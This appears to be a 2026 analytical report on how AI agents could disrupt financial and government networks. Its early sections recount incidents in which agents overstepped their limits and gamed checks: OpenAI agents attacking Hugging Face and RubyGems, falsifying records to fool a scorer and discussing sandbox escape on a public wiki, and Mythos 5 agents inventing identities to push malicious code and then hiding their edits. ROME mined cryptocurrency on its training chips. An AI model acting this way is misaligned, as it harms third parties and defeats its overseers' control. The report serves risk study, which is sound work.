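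The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. Such objections rarely stopped the agents from continuing the attack itself. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

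These findings about motives are less certain than the timeline. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though agents running on that model had joined the attack. The researchers caught several errors in its analysis and could not rule out deception. At least 96 transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified while testing ways to fool the scorer, although the falsifications the researchers found were small and obvious.

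### A public wiki and RubyGems

While OpenAI's agents were leaving notes inside the company, other agents were doing much the same in public. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages to a German site, DSEwiki, over six weeks. They used 3,700 different names, but the number of agents may differ, since one agent could use several names and several agents could share one.

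Accounts of the agents' task differ. According to Ars Technica, it was probably a test of hacking ability. The researchers who found the messages, quoted in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), think the agents were looking up information on the web, with permission to read sites but not to write on them. The researchers' account fits better with the agents' attempt to preserve a page about construction wages. The agents shared answers and asked one another for help, but they also discussed ways to attack the wiki and impersonate its moderators.

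According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, the agents noticed on 19 June that a moderator was deleting their pages in alphabetical order, and began making backup copies with names that would come last. Their activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had shut them down, and resumed briefly at the start of July. The agents were protecting their notes, which they needed because their tasks seem to have had a time limit, and did not try to preserve themselves.

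The direct harm was small. Messages filled someone else's website, and a volunteer had to remove them. Independent researchers made the incident public in September. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it, although employees said they had known for weeks.

Within days, researchers found more sites. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes unauthorised access and messages by agents that seemed to be OpenAI's. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) counts likely activity on at least 14 sites, but volunteers could see only the agents' posts, not who was running them. OpenAI had acknowledged only the wiki. The additional sites are good reason to think that the list of known cases is incomplete,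 but they are weak evidence about any particular company.

Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI agents under evaluation also attacked RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language. Kapoor and Narayanan, citing Reuters, say the agents tried to upload malicious software. This case is more worrying for banks and agencies than the wiki case, because many organisations install software from such services automatically.

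### Mythos 5 in a British government test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience less than a week after OpenAI's alarm. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a security exercise by seven models. Each agent had to solve a challenge inside a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

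In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had rejected a much milder approach to a real person. Agents also left public messages for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had set up.

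The activity ran from 25 to 28 July. AISI's general security monitoring then flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. The maintainer had refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. But it acknowledges that several cases only narrowly avoided harm, and that this depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it also had not told them to avoid the internet. The agents therefore used their permitted access for purposes AISI had not foreseen, and none of them escaped the test environment or attacked AISI's own systems. A bank would face the same problem if an agent that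 was allowed to send emails used them to deceive a supplier.

AISI concludes that the agents acted to complete the exercise. A mistake in the instructions led some to believe that no permitted solution existed, but others behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. It is also unclear how far the agents understood that they were deceiving real people, so the case is stronger evidence of the behaviour than of an intention to harm anyone.

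### Computing power diverted to cryptocurrency mining

In the cases so far, agents mostly sought information, but ROME, an open-source agent for programming and similar work, took computing power. Its developers describe in *Let It Flow* (2025) how they discovered this while training it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to explore the internal network, and some like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder, but the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The developers compared the alert times with their own records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. They also found from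 the logs that the agent had started the relevant actions itself.

The agent used some of the team's graphics processors, the chips used for training, to mine cryptocurrency. It also opened a remote connection to an outside computer. Neither action was part of its assigned tasks or necessary to complete them. The mining took capacity away from training, raised costs and exposed the team to legal trouble.

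This is literally resource reallocation, although it is hard to judge how significant it was. The developers' account does not include the amount mined or the number of times it happened. The purpose is also unclear. Omohundro predicts that a system will acquire money it can use, but mining did not help ROME with the tasks it was scored on. The developers regard the behaviour as a side effect of letting an agent use tools freely during training. The agent might have been reproducing a pattern common in the code it had learned from, or it might have installed software that contained a mining program. The logs make the second explanation less likely, but outsiders would need to see them to rule it out.

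The case still matters to anyone who runs agents on valuable machines, because it shows that an agent can waste its owner's computing power without a plan or any use for the proceeds. A firewall flagged the activity before the people in charge of training noticed it. The team responded by building tasks with hidden temptations and training the agent on examples of safe behaviour.

### What agents can do and how often they do it

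To survive without its operator, an agent would need money or computing power, a copy of its own model, and a place where the copy could keep running. AISI researchers tested these abilities separately in *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025). Given ten attempts at a task, the best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest versions, the number fell to 9. Models could set up computers at cloud companies and copy a model's files when security was simple, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running.

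One success in ten attempts is a generous standard, because an agent with a 6.7% chance of success on each independent attempt would meet it half the time. An agent that needed several such successes in a row would usually fail. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and models have improved so much since then that these results are best read as a minimum. The Hugging Face attack also suggests that an agent prevented from opening an account by an identity check could use somebody else's. The site rejected some agents as bots, but the group already had working accounts that belonged to other people. As Ball observed, though, those agents did not copy themselves to other computers, so the attack is little evidence of whether an agent could keep itself running.

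How often agents exceed their access depends heavily on the setting. In the table, the figure for all of OpenAI's agents is based on reading "tens of thousands" as at least 20,000.

| Setting | Agents or runs | Share that took unsanctioned action |
|---|---|---|
| All ExploitGym agents launched from 7 July | At least 20,000 | At most 3.5% joined the attack |
| Agents on the message board as the attack grew | 533 | More than 90% joined the attack |
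| Mythos 5 in the AISI test | 43 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in the AISI test | 35 | 3% |
| The five other models in the AISI test | 44 | 0% |

OpenAI's agents were much more likely to attack Hugging Face when they were in contact with other agents. Few of the agents it launched ever did so, but nearly all of those active on the message board at the peak did. The AISI figures come from small samples. The other five models had no incidents in 44 runs, but their true rate could still be as high as about 7%. The runs were also not independent, because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

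Ordinary safeguards lower these rates. OpenAI later measured how readily its models compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. As a rough illustration, a hundredfold cut would reduce 3.5% to 0.035%, or 7 agents in 20,000. Seven agents working separately would probably achieve little. If they found one another and recruited the rest, the outcome would be hard to predict from the original rate.

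That measurement comes from one kind of evaluation, so it may not hold for a bank's payment agents. It does suggest that those agents would behave much better than the ones in the incident, as long as the bank keeps the safeguards on. A bank that runs millions of tasks should still expect occasional failures, particularly on tasks that cannot be completed as instructed.

### Where the cases fall on the five links

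The table places each case on the five links of the full scenario.

| Case | Self-improvement | Resource reallocation | Bank or government networks reached | Network failure | Control not promptly regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research agents | Shared notes and tools | Pooled computing budgets; used others' accounts and servers | None known | An internal OpenAI service | No, once OpenAI noticed |
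| Public wiki | Shared notes | Used the site for storage | None known | None known | No |
| RubyGems | None known | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| AISI test | Instructions for later agents | Created and reused accounts | No attack on AISI's systems | None known | No |
| ROME | None known | Used training chips for mining | None known | None known | None known |

Resource reallocation is the best-supported step in this scenario. OpenAI, for example, had allotted computing power to separate evaluations, but agents spent it on joint projects. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and agents recruiting for risky experiments looked for those with little budget left.

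Self-improvement occurred only in its weakest form, as self-editing. Agents saved what they had learned, wrote tools and passed both on. One agent that was running out of budget handed its research to a new agent that had the same exercise and far more computing left, and the new agent took over the work. Wijk and colleagues doubt that any one agent could have achieved alone some of what the group did. No agent trained a better model. OpenAI's training did reward some of the cheating, which may have made the next agents more inclined to cheat, but the company directed that training, not the agents.

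Of these cases, the outage on 4 July came closest to a network failure. The agents' combined activity was enough to bring down a service they all used, without any agent needing to intend it. This supports the idea that an AI could disrupt a network as a side effect, although a payment system would have much stronger protection against overload than an internal service for researchers.

No agent in these cases kept running after its operators tried to stop it. OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents for weeks, so the incident fits the EU's wording for loss of control. It fits the International AI Safety Report's 2026 definition poorly, because OpenAI began stopping the runs on the day of the alarm. But after OpenAI fixed the faults it knew about and erased the message board in early July, agents regained internet access and built a new board by 8 July.

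No agent in these cases is known to have reached a bank's payment operations or a government agency's services. The attempts to plant code at RubyGems and in the open-source project were the most similar to that, because an agent that changes trusted software can get its code into organisations it has never attacked.

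## How a disruption would spread through banks and markets

No AI agent is publicly known to have stopped a bank's payments, so estimates of the damage come from simulations, trading accidents and ordinary outages. These suggest that trouble could spread when banks don't receive money they were counting on, when automated traders react to the same prices, or when many firms lose the same supplier. In each case, the cause matters less once a disruption has begun. For example, a bank that cannot send payments harms other banks in the same way whether an attacker, its own AI or a bad software update is responsible.

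### Why a bank that cannot send drains the others

Banks hold reserves, which are the balances in their accounts at the central bank. When a customer of one bank makes a large payment to a customer of another, the first bank instructs the central bank to move reserves from its account to the second bank's. In the United States, most such payments between financial institutions go through Fedwire, a payment system that the Federal Reserve runs. Fedwire payments are final, so the sender cannot take them back.

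A bank's balance rises when it is sent money, even if its own computers are down, so a broken bank keeps taking in money but pays none out. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) calls such a bank a "liquidity black hole", where liquidity means money that a bank can pay out at once. Other banks notice quickly because they use the money coming in to pay what they owe. In 2018 Fedwire carried about $2.8 trillion a day, while American banks held between $1.8 trillion and $2.3 trillion in reserves, so the average dollar of reserves changed hands more than once a day.

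Suppose there are four banks, A, B, C and D. Each day, A pays $6 billion to B, $4 billion to C and $2 billion to D, and receives the same amounts back. C and B also pay each other $3 billion, and C and D pay each other $1 billion. On a normal day, every bank ends with the reserves it started with. The table shows what happens if A can receive payments but not send them, and then if C reacts by holding on to its money.

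| Bank | Reserves at the start ($ billion) | End of day if A cannot send | End of day if C also stops paying B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 22 | 22 |
| B | 8 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The total is $28 billion in every column, so no money has disappeared, but A now holds $12 billion that the others expected to get back. In the last column, C pays A, sees that nothing is coming in, and stops its other payments. This restores C's reserves, but B, which could have got through the day with $2 billion to spare, is now $1 billion short and must borrow or delay its own payments.

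### The New York Fed's "pre-mortem"

Eisenbach and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, ran the same experiment on real payments. They called it a pre-mortem because it studied a crippling cyberattack before one happened. They used records of Fedwire payments throughout 2018 and each bank's end-of-day reserves. The institutions they studied accounted for about half of Fedwire's participants and about three quarters of its payments by value.

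For each day, the economists chose one of the five banks that sent the most money and deleted all its outgoing payments. They left every other payment in place and recalculated the reserves of the remaining banks. They counted a bank as impaired if its reserves fell below

b = r̄ − 2σ,

where r̄ is the bank's average over the previous 30 days and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much its reserves usually vary. A bank that normally holds about $10 billion, with a standard deviation of $1 billion, would be impaired below $8 billion.

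On average, the loss of one large bank's payments impaired 6% of the other institutions. These included some of the largest, so they held about 38% of bank assets, excluding those of the attacked bank. In the journal version, published under the same title, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022) put the average at 31% of the network. The share is so high because the five most active banks send almost half of the money on Fedwire, much of it to one another.

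The bank in the example above still has almost $8 billion to pay out when it becomes "impaired", and it may be able to carry on as usual. The 38% is therefore best read as the share of the banking system that would be unusually short of reserves by evening. The share that would fail or stop paying would be much smaller.

The first simulation also assumes that nobody reacts. In a second version, a bank stops sending payments for the rest of the day once its net outflow exceeds the highest level it reached in 2018. This barely changes the number of impaired banks, but healthy banks then hold back payments worth about three quarters of a day's US economic output. Including the attacked bank's own payments, the total averages more than 2.5 days' output. Comparing payments with output is a little misleading, because Fedwire handles more than 30 times the country's daily output on an ordinary day.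 Still, some of the missing payments would be wages and suppliers' bills.

An attacker could do more damage by choosing the day. The impact was about 11% greater on predictably busy days and about 63% greater on each bank's worst day. A malfunctioning AI would hit such a day only by chance, though it might be more likely to fail when markets are in turmoil, because payments then look unlike those it was trained on. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025) found in *When It Rains, It Pours* that the impact would have been about 50% greater in late February and early March 2020, when the pandemic reached financial markets, than in the rest of that year.

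How long a disruption lasts matters more than its timing. If A in the four-bank example could not send payments for five days and the others kept paying it, they would send it a total of $60 billion. B, C and D started with $18 billion together, so they would need to borrow $42 billion. In the 2018 data, other banks were short by $122 billion on average after one day and about $1 trillion after five.

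The study also shows that an attacker might need few targets. On 23 of the 250 business days in 2018, a group of American banks with under $10 billion in assets could have impaired one of the top five banks by failing together. On average, this took 24 of the smaller banks. When Eisenbach and colleagues added small branches of foreign banks, which often make large payments, this became possible on 180 days, and on half of those days one or two institutions were enough. But to identify the right institutions, an attacker would have needed confidential data about every institution's payments and reserves.

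All of these figures come from simulations. According to Eisenbach and colleagues, no cyberattack had caused a truly systemic crisis in the US financial system as of January 2025.

### Automated trading

In financial markets, trouble can spread without any payment failing. On 6 May 2010 an investment firm decided to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth more than $4 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. The firm left the sale to a program, which sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

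To sell everything at that rate, the program needed total trading of

75,000 / 0.09 ≈ 833,000 contracts,

or about 42,000 a minute for the 20 minutes the sale took. The weakness of the rule is that volume does not measure how many people want to buy. If fast traders sell the same contracts back and forth among themselves, volume goes up, and the program sells faster into a market with no new buyers.

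Markets were already nervous that day because of bad economic news from Europe. In his statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), recounts how traders who profit from price differences carried the shock into other markets within minutes. Buyers withdrew, and some shares then traded at prices that Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*, an outline of the official findings, calls absurd.

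An automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures contracts for five seconds, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the final report by staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The pause helped ease selling pressure, buyers returned and the price soon began to recover. But the pause did not apply to individual shares. In the 20 minutes before 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from their values moments earlier. Exchanges cancelled those trades after the market closed, and regulators later introduced pauses for single stocks.

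On 1 August 2012, a system containing discontinued code at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, tried to fill 212 small customer orders, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. In 45 minutes it sent more than 4 million orders to the market. The fault left Knight owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want in 80 companies and owing $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, according to the SEC order that Courthouse News quotes. Knight lost more than $460 million closing these positions.

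If trading in one stock had been paused, Knight's system could still have traded the other 153. These pauses respond to prices, which don't show whether a particular firm's orders are a mistake. A limit inside Knight on how much its system could buy would have worked better. The SEC found that an internal system at Knight had sent staff 97 automated emails about the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them.

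Both programs followed their code, using permissions their owners had given them, and neither was an AI that learned or had aims of its own. These cases therefore illustrate the worry about trusted systems much better than the worry about hostile ones. They also show how little time people might have to respond. A fraud team that checks its dashboard every two hours would have missed both events entirely.

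The damage stayed fairly contained, however. In 2010, futures prices recovered the same afternoon, and the loss in 2012 fell mainly on Knight. For a trading accident to become a banking crisis, it would have to cause losses that banks could not absorb or coincide with a payment failure. Such a coincidence is a little more likely than it sounds, because volatile markets generate more payments. Eisenbach and colleagues found that a 10-point rise in the VIX, a common index of expected share-price swings, was associated with about $70 billion more in Fedwire payments a day.

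### AI traders that react alike

The 2010 crash began with one program, but the Bank of England is more concerned about many AI systems making the same decision at once. Its *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) explains that this might happen if firms buy the same few models or data, or separately arrive at similar designs. After a shock, these firms might all sell together and push prices down further, which would force firms that had invested borrowed money to sell too.

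Similarity between trading systems is dangerous even if each system is no worse than a human trader. Suppose 100 traders each have a 10% chance of selling everything after a piece of bad news. On average, 10 of them sell. If they decide independently, the chance that more than 20 sell is less than one in a thousand. If all 100 follow a single decision from the same model, the average is still 10, but there is a 10% chance that everybody sells. A supervisor who tested each trader separately would find no difference between the two markets.

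The Bank also considers systems that do harm deliberately. An AI trader might learn that it makes more money in a crisis and act to make one more likely, or it might collude with others without its managers realising. This misalignment would arise from an ordinary commercial instruction to make money. But wider use of AI could also steady markets, for example by helping firms notice earlier that they have borrowed too much.

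In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, cited evidence that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. But she warned in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that this could change quickly. In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank told Parliament that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms deployed more advanced AI.

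Members of the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the authorities of waiting to see what happened. The Bank of England disagreed and pointed to its own tests, Reuters reported in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). One of these became *Project Logos* (2026), which the Bank for International Settlements launched in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. It has AI agents manage investment portfolios in a simulated market so that central banks can see which features make them act alike. The researchers also plan to compare the agents with simpler rule-based programs and test ways of changing their behaviour. The simulation can reveal that agents tend to sell together, but the size of the risk also depends on how many firms will let such agents manage real money, which a simulation can't show.

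### Shared suppliers

Banks buy much of their software and computing from the same companies. On 19 July 2024, a flawed update from CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, including about 8.5 million Windows machines by Microsoft's estimate. The Bank of England lists this failure among the causes of several temporary outages in important banking and payment services. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little more than an hour, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

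The CrowdStrike update was routine maintenance on a product meant to protect its customers. Breeden concludes from this that, although banks must install fixes faster because AI is finding so many weaknesses in software, each hurried fix carries some risk of causing an outage itself.

Eisenbach and colleagues also simulated the loss of a supplier. They used confidential customer lists to find a company that manages data and systems for several large and medium-sized banks, and assumed that none of its customers could send payments for a day. On average, banks holding 60% of the system's assets became impaired, compared with 38% when a single top-five bank was hit.

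A real case was much milder. *The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2023) studies an attack that forced a major supplier of banking technology offline for several days. The paper uses confidential payment data and does not name the supplier or give the date. On the first and worst day, the supplier's customers sent 33% fewer Fedwire payments than other banks, and 46% less by value. But the attack disrupted only 0.32% of all Fedwire payments that day.

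The two results differ partly because the largest American banks usually connect to Fedwire directly, so this supplier's customers accounted for only a small share of payments. The simulation also assumed that customers could send no payments, whereas the real ones found other ways to pay. The 60% figure is therefore a reasonable guide to the disruption a supplier to the biggest banks could cause if every alternative failed, but a poor forecast for a typical supplier.

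AI could add new suppliers of this kind. The Bank of England describes a future in which many firms rely on one vendor's model to serve customers, and an outage leaves those firms unable to make urgent payments. About half of the financial firms that responded to its 2024 survey said they only partly understood the AI they were using. During an outage, such a bank might struggle to tell whether its own controls or the vendor's model had failed, and switching vendors would be even harder.

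### Lloyd's $3.5 trillion

The best-known estimate of the cost of a major attack on payments comes from the insurance market Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. Lloyd's (2023) described a "hypothetical but plausible" cyberattack on a major payment system that disrupts business worldwide. It would cost the global economy $3.5 trillion over five years, less than 1% of world output in that period. The United States would lose $1.1 trillion, China $470 billion and Japan $200 billion.

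The $3.5 trillion is an average of three versions of the Lloyd's scenario, weighted by the probability Lloyd's gives each. The mildest version costs $2.2 trillion and the most extreme $16 trillion.

| Version | Probability | Also described as |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 3.32% | Once in 30 years |
| Severe | 0.50% | Once in 200 years |
| Extreme | 0.12% | Once in 1,000 years |

The probabilities add up to 3.94%. Multiplying this by the average loss gives

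0.0394 × $3.5 trillion ≈ $138 billion,

which matches the expected loss of $140 billion that Lloyd's reports. The mildest version makes up most of the total probability, so it has most influence on the average.

There is a problem with the period, though. Lloyd's describes these as probabilities for the next five years, but an event that happens once in 30 years has a 3.3% chance of happening in a single year. If the percentages are annual, the chance of some version occurring within five years is

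1 − (1 − 0.0394)⁵ ≈ 18%,

and the expected loss over that time is more than $600 billion. Anyone who uses the $140 billion figure should first find out which reading is correct.

Lloyd's assumes that the attack happens and causes widespread disruption, so its estimate is not evidence of how easily an attacker could cause such disruption. The scenario also describes a general cyberattack, with no particular assumption about AI. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* notes that Lloyd's did not consider the scenario likely, and that the British government had also found a catastrophic attack on the financial system unlikely. Both judgments date from 2023 or earlier, before AI agents could carry out attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

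### What Andrew Bailey told the G20

By the summer of 2026 the authorities were more worried. On 31 August the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial regulators in 24 countries and jurisdictions, published a letter to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 group of major economies. The letter was from Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and is governor of the Bank of England.

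According to FSB (2026), the most immediate concern about the newest AI models is their possible effect on cyber risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes Bailey's warning that AI could change the speed, scale and economics of attacks and so undermine confidence across the whole market, especially because financial firms depend on a few outside suppliers. According to the letter, governments should prioritize the safe release and deployment of models, and financial firms should make sure that they and their suppliers can recover from an attack.

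*New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Bailey's complaint that many jurisdictions lack "protocols" for managing how companies develop, release and deploy advanced models. According to Fitzgerald, the letter came after the attack on Hugging Face but did not address it directly.

The letter is mainly about people who use AI to attack banks. It also mentions the models' growing autonomy, and better control over their release might also prevent some accidents. But it does not warn that an AI acting alone is about to bring down the financial system. The letter also describes an ordinary financial risk from AI. Investors have borrowed more to buy shares, and optimism about AI has pushed some prices so high that a fall could be disorderly.

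Other British warnings also focus on cyberattacks. In May, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury said the newest models might already exceed skilled practitioners in some areas of hacking, according to Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI*. Breeden came closer to the loss-of-control scenario in June, raising as a question for planners what would happen if models became harder to evaluate and control. Breeden also noted that some models behave differently in tests than in real use, but named cyberattacks as the most pressing concern.

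Preparations that focus on attackers would only partly help a bank whose own AI has failed. Plans for recovering from an attack should still help, because the bank needs working backups either way, but measures to keep powerful models away from criminals would not.

### What limits the damage

**Separate backups.** The supplier attack that Kotidis and Schreft studied is the best evidence on safeguards, because people used them during the attack. Fedwire has several slower, more manual backup methods for sending payments, and the supplier's customers switched to them. Without these backups, the attack would have disrupted 0.7% of all Fedwire payments on the first day instead of 0.32%, so they prevented more than half of the disruption. The banks still started slowly each day, and their staff needed authorisation in advance and had to prove their identity. A bank that let an AI manage its staff's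 accounts could therefore lose these backups along with the main system.

The Federal Reserve also kept Fedwire open into the evening. This let the affected banks send 6% more by value on the first day, because they gave priority to large payments. Banks that had not received money they expected used the extra hours to catch up, which helped stop the shortage from spreading further.

Breeden has suggested that important firms might also need a completely separate system to switch to, or the ability to rebuild their main systems quickly from bare machines. Banks might also take over one another's basic functions in an emergency, as Ukrainian banks have prepared to do since 2022. These are proposals. A separate system would protect a bank only if that system didn't run the same faulty AI.

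**Halts.** Breeden also raised the possibility of a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The five-second pause in 2010 is encouraging, because it gave buyers time to return. The difficulty would be covering enough of the market, since shares outside that pause kept falling. For payments, Eisenbach and colleagues mention a bank holiday, in which the authorities close banks while engineers repair the systems. This stops the drain on other banks, but it also stops people from receiving wages and paying bills, so a long closure would be unwelcome.

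**Reconciliation.** After a failure, a bank can rebuild its records by comparing them with those of other banks and the central bank. In the four-bank example, the Federal Reserve would still know that A held $22 billion even if A's records were gone, but A would need to work out which customers owned the money. If an attack corrupted the data at a major bank, Eisenbach and colleagues expected the reconciliation to be "unprecedented", as quoted in Dark Reading's *NY Fed Reveals Implications of Cyberattack on US Financial System* (2020). It would be slower if the error had gone unnoticed for long. According to data they cite, financial firms took more than half a year on average to identify a breach.

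**Central bank lending.** Among the banks left short of money in the supplier attack, smaller ones were more likely to borrow from the Federal Reserve. Larger ones borrowed from other banks, and the very largest drew on their own reserves. Lending suits this problem because the missing money is in the broken bank's account and will come back. In the four-bank example, a loan of $1 billion to B would repair the damage that C caused by hoarding. Even that loan could be unnecessary if the central bank told everyone early in the day that A was broken. B, C and D could then keep their $12 billion and pay one another as usual, although A's customers would have to wait.

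The shortfall is manageable for a day or two, but by the fifth day of the simulation it reaches $1 trillion, roughly a fifth of the Federal Reserve's balance sheet at the time. The Federal Reserve can create that much money. It supplied very large amounts in March 2020, and Eisenbach and colleagues found that the simulated impact of an attack began to fall that month. But a loan only replaces payments that have not arrived. A bank with corrupted records still won't know whom to pay, and it will keep taking in money that it cannot send until someone repairs those records.

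## How a disruption would spread through government networks

Unlike a bank, a government agency cannot always rebuild damaged records from other institutions' copies, because the state's register of land, companies or residents is often the only authoritative one. Agencies also consult one another's records throughout the day, so if the tax office loses its income data, the benefits office may be unable to assess claims even though its own computers still work.

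### What agencies share

Arrangements differ between countries, but the dependencies in this table are common.

| Service | What it often needs from elsewhere | What stops without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Population register, login supplier | Anything that requires proof of identity |
| Tax and customs | Login service, company register | Tax returns and import declarations |
| Benefit payments | Income data from the tax office, payment system | New claims, then regular payments |
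| Official registers | Staff logins, hosting company | Property sales, and checks by other agencies |
| Emergency communication | Staff accounts, telephone and data networks | Coordination during the outage itself |

Governments have good reasons to share systems between services. Suppose that five services each have their own login, and that each login fails on four days a year. The public loses 20 days of service, but rarely loses more than one service at once. If a better, shared login fails on only one day a year, the public loses only five days of service, but all on the same date. On that day, staff who could have handled a single failure by telephone or on paper have to handle five.

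Communication networks can also fail for ordinary reasons. In November 2026, a classified network at the US National Security Agency (NSA) went down. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say* that there were no immediate signs of a cyberattack and that the outage may have been linked to software upgrades.

Agencies also use the same cryptography to check that logins and signed documents are genuine. On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other US government bodies said that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat but called for rapid upgrades. A serious weakness in shared cryptography would be harder to contain than a broken login service, because every agency that relied on the same method would need to replace it at about the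 same time.

### From a failed login to unpaid benefits and delayed imports

In a hypothetical country, the public and civil servants use the same login service, and an AI system decides which login attempts are genuine. One Monday morning, the system starts rejecting nearly everyone.

At first, the benefits agency only loses the ability to process new claims. On Wednesday it has to send a file of 400,000 payments, but the two officials who must approve it cannot log in. On Friday the money does not arrive, and some recipients miss their rent or loan payments. The agency has the funds and a correct list of recipients throughout. It could ask for a repeat of last month's payments, which would include some people who no longer qualify, but only if somebody had arranged this beforehand.

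Importers declare their goods through the same login system that customs officers use to look up what each importer owes. When it fails, the officers switch to paper and clear 300 containers a day instead of the usual 1,000. By the time engineers repair it ten days later, 7,000 containers are waiting. Customs can then clear 1,200 a day by working overtime, but 1,000 new containers still arrive daily, so the queue shrinks by only 200 a day and takes another 35 days to disappear.

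In general, if a containers arrive each day, staff can clear m by hand and c after the repair, an outage of d days leaves a queue that lasts a further

d(a − m) / (c − a) days.

Doubling the manual rate to 600 would cut the 35 days to 20. Raising the rate after the repair from 1,200 to 1,400 instead would cut the 35 days to 17.5. An agency that normally runs close to capacity, as public agencies often do, will therefore still be behind long after its computers are working again.

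### Costa Rica in 2022

The attack on Costa Rica is the best-documented case of many state services failing together. It began on 18 April 2022 at the Finance Ministry, which collects taxes, pays public employees and oversees customs. A criminal group called Conti used ransomware, which makes data unusable until the victim pays. The group demanded $10 million from the ministry, according to the security company ThreatDown.

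*Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, reports that the attack targeted 27 public institutions, including the ministries of science and labour, the weather institute and the Social Security Fund, which runs most health care. According to ThreatDown, the attackers also disabled the administrative systems of an electricity agency serving about 160,000 people. QCostarica reports that on 31 May, as the country was starting to recover, a second attack with different ransomware took the Social Security Fund offline. The new president had already declared a national emergency, the first by any government over a cyberattack.

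A Council of Europe presentation from Costa Rica, *Costa Rica, breve reseña sobre el incidente, tratamiento y respuesta*, describes the effects on the main services, as do reports from the time.

| Service | What people lost | Workaround | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | Online returns | Paper procedures | Two months |
| Public salaries | Payment on time | Staff applied by email, on paper or by hand | Not recorded |
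| Customs | Electronic processing of imports and exports | Paper procedures | Two months or more |
| Health care | Digital patient records; prompt operations, appointments and test results | Care without electronic records | Two months |

The account of the salary workaround comes from a post on the forum of the security company Bitdefender. Sources disagree about when some services returned. The consultancy Asero says the customs and tax systems restarted together after almost two months, but QCostarica reported that customs was still down after two months and the tax system had been back for weeks. According to a tax notice summarised by the accounting firm EY, the tax platform officially returned on 26 June, 69 days after the attack began. The notice also let officials extend deadlines if they faced the queue problem from the port example, a backlog that exceeded their capacity.

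The World Bank estimates that the economy lost about $30 million a day for 56 days. The total is about $1.6 billion, which is 2.3% of GDP, or roughly $300 for each of the country's five million people. This total is uncertain. Asero attributes the same daily figure to a chamber of foreign commerce, whose members were suffering from the customs failure and could not easily measure losses elsewhere. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law quotes $38 million a day, for a total of $2.1 billion. Multiplying the daily loss by 56 also counts delayed shipments as lost ones. If businesses later recovered half of what they had missed, the lasting cost would be about $0.8 billion.

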